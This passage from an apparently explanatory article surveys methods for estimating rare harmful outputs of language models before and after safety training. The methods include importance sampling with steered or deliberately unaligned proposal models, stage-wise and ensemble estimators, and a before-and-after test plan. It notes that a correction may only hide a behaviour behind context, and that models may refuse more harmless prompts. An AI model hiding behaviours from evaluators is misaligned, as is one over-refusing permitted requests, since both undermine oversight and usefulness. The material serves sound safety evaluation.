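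This is especially dangerous in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose training cuts blunt failures to 0.1 per million but raises polite ones to 12 per million. With the same proposal, two runs in three would give an estimate of about 0.1 per million, even though the true rate had risen. The developer should build a new proposal for the trained model and check that it produces several forms of the failure.

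*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses steered models as proposals and blends them with the original model to keep the importance weights from becoming too large. On five models, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. Because 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one such failure on average, they cannot confirm much smaller estimates, such as the 1 in 8 million above. Ordinary sampling did confirm that the riskiest rewordings quickly produced harmful answers.

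In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested much rarer events, with independently estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. They train a copy of the model to produce the event and use it as the proposal. A differentiable score guides the training, so training can begin before anyone has seen an example of the event. The method limits how far the copy moves from the original and tightens the limit when a few samples start to dominate the estimate.

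The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute used to train the copy, for events that depended on particular tokens appearing and had probabilities from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to detect a ten-thousandfold fall, but not a twofold one. These events are also much easier to define than dangerous advice, and the largest model tested had only 2.6 billion parameters.

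### Reaching a failure in stages

Another approach divides a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) writes the event's probability as a product of the conditional probabilities of reaching successively higher scores. If six steps each have a probability of 10%, the event has a probability of 1 in a million. With 1,000 independent samples at each step, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million responses for the same precision.

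Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC, which Xun and colleagues describe in their PosteriorBench paper, uses a classifier's score to guide its sampler towards a rare behaviour in stages. This requires a score that rises as a response approaches the behaviour. Most behaviours have no such score, so they left the method out of their benchmark. Among the samplers they tested, those with lower KL divergence from the model's real failures tended to give more accurate importance-sampling estimates.

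*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws every token from the model under test and changes only how computation is divided among responses. Suppose the method starts 100 responses with a weight of 0.01 each, and after a few tokens two look more likely to become harmful. It might replace those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, and keep 50 of the others, which share the remaining 0.98. If one of the 50 copies ends in a failure, it adds 0.0004 to the estimate. A poor guess about which responses look risky makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

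In a toxic-story test on a 33-million-parameter model, the best version of the method gave an average estimate of 12.5 failures per million, compared with 12.4 from about a million ordinary samples. The close match was partly luck, because individual runs varied by more than the average estimate and the ordinary samples contained only about 13 failures. By the paper's own measure, the method needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling.

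Its main advantage appears when the definition of the behaviour changes. Liu and colleagues collected samples for a strict definition of toxicity, then reused them for a broader one. These are the estimates per million for one prompt:

| Method | Strict definition | Broader definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 44 | 289 |
| Importance sampling with steering | 45 | 121 |
| Weighted ensemble | 42 | 285 |

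The steered proposal had concentrated on the original behaviour, so it rarely produced the newly included responses. Developers of preference datasets could make a similar mistake by estimating risk only for the kind of failure that appears in the rejected responses.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimate a model's rate of rare failures by extrapolating from blends of that model with a less safe version of it. They blend the two models' logits in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of that rate falls roughly linearly as the safer model's share of the blend increases. If the compliance rate is 10% at a 50% share and 1% at a 70% share, extending the line gives about 1 in 3,200 for the safer model alone.

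On Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to distinguish prompts that elicited a harmful answer within 100,000 attempts from those that did not. This tests how well the method ranks prompts, so it is weaker evidence of whether the predicted rates are accurate. If training makes the line curve, comparing the models before and after training could be misleading.

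### Rare outputs over random prompts

The methods so far mostly hold the prompt fixed and vary the response. Research on low-probability estimation does the reverse. It draws prompts at random from a known distribution, has the model always output its most probable next token, and estimates what share of prompts leads to a particular token. Ordinary sampling with 10,000 draws can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10 billion from one of 1 in 100 quintillion, because both almost always give a count of zero.

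One solution is importance sampling over prompts. Yang and colleagues explain that it uses gradients and random changes to search for prompts that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. Pernice and Aranguri say it performed best in early tests of this problem. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that for the rarest tokens, the search often finds no triggering prompt, so the estimate is zero.

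A second solution, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each of the model's internal activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different prompts. A sample of 1,000 prompts gives a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if no real prompt did. The method assumes the two parts are independent. It first transforms the activations to remove correlations, but other kinds of dependence can remain, and the same paper finds that the resulting errors mostly make rare events look too common.

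In a safety test, an overestimate wastes effort on a harmless behaviour, while a false zero can lead to the release of a dangerous model. Both solutions are also far from handling dangerous advice or tool use, where the behaviour unfolds over many tokens and the distribution of prompts isn't precisely known.

### Tracking known failures

A developer with access to token probabilities can also keep a fixed set of dangerous responses and record the log-probability of each before and after training. This takes one pass through the model per response and can detect changes in failures far too rare to sample.

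The weakness is that another wording may have gained what the recorded one lost, a form of likelihood displacement. Jones and colleagues point out that two sentences can give the same chemical recipe with the ingredients in a different order, and a check on one will miss the other. Suppose a dangerous answer has two wordings, with these probabilities per billion responses:

| | Before | After | Ratio |
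|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded wording | 40 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Paraphrase | 60 | 200 | 3.33 |
| Total | 100 | 200.4 | 2.00 |

The recorded wording is a hundred times rarer, but the danger has doubled. If the developer has a random sample of the original model's real failures, instead of a hand-picked list, importance sampling gives the change in the total:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(S \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(S \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

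Here $S$ is the set of all dangerous responses, and the average is over failures sampled from the original model. In the example, 40% of these failures have a ratio of 0.01 and 60% have a ratio of 3.33, so the average is 2.00. A developer might instead average the changes in log-probability, but this gives −1.12, which looks like a threefold improvement. The average log change can never understate the improvement, because any shift between forms of the failure lowers it.

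Averaging the ratios works poorly for long responses because one response can dominate the result. It also misses forms of the behaviour that are absent from the sample. Developers should also track the probability of harmless responses of similar length and style. If these lose as much probability as the dangerous ones, training may only have changed how the model writes.

### A before-and-after test plan

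1. Before building any preference pairs, divide the prompts into training and test groups by topic, so that two wordings of one request do not end up in both. Reserve some triggers and some dangerous behaviours for the test alone. A trigger could be a language, a document format or a set of tools.
2. Choose behaviours with a range of starting rates, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If the proportional reduction shrinks as the behaviours get rarer, the rarest ones have probably improved least.
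3. Train a control model on the same data without the dangerous rejected responses. General preference training may account for some of the change.
4. Test the original, trained and control models with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge. Count failures where they are common enough, and use importance sampling elsewhere. Report the rule-of-three bound for each group separately. For example, 10,000 clean responses to prompts with a reserved trigger leave a possible failure rate of 0.03% on such prompts, however many other responses were clean.
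5. Include harmless prompts with the same sensitive words, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
6. Search the trained model for new failures. As Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) notes, tests written by people cover only risks that someone has already thought of. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* offers one way to look further. It exaggerates the difference between the logits before and after training, so that a behaviour which training made slightly more common appears often enough to see. The exaggerated samples show what to test for, but not how often it happens.

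The results can then distinguish between several explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Failures fall only on the training prompts | The model learned those prompts and little else |
| They also fall on new prompts, but not with reserved triggers | The correction depends on context, and the behaviour may be hidden |
| They fall with reserved triggers, but reserved behaviours do not change | The model learned to avoid this behaviour in general, but not danger more broadly |
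| Reserved behaviours fall too | The correction generalizes, at least to behaviours like those in the test |
| The control model improves just as much | The dangerous rejected responses were unnecessary |
| Refusals of harmless prompts rise as well | Some of the improvement comes from refusing more of everything |
| Recorded responses become less probable, but the estimated failure rate does not fall | The failures have taken another form |

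These explanations hold only while the reserved material stays out of training. If a developer sees failures with a reserved trigger and adds pairs to correct them, that trigger becomes part of the training set, and the next test needs a new one.
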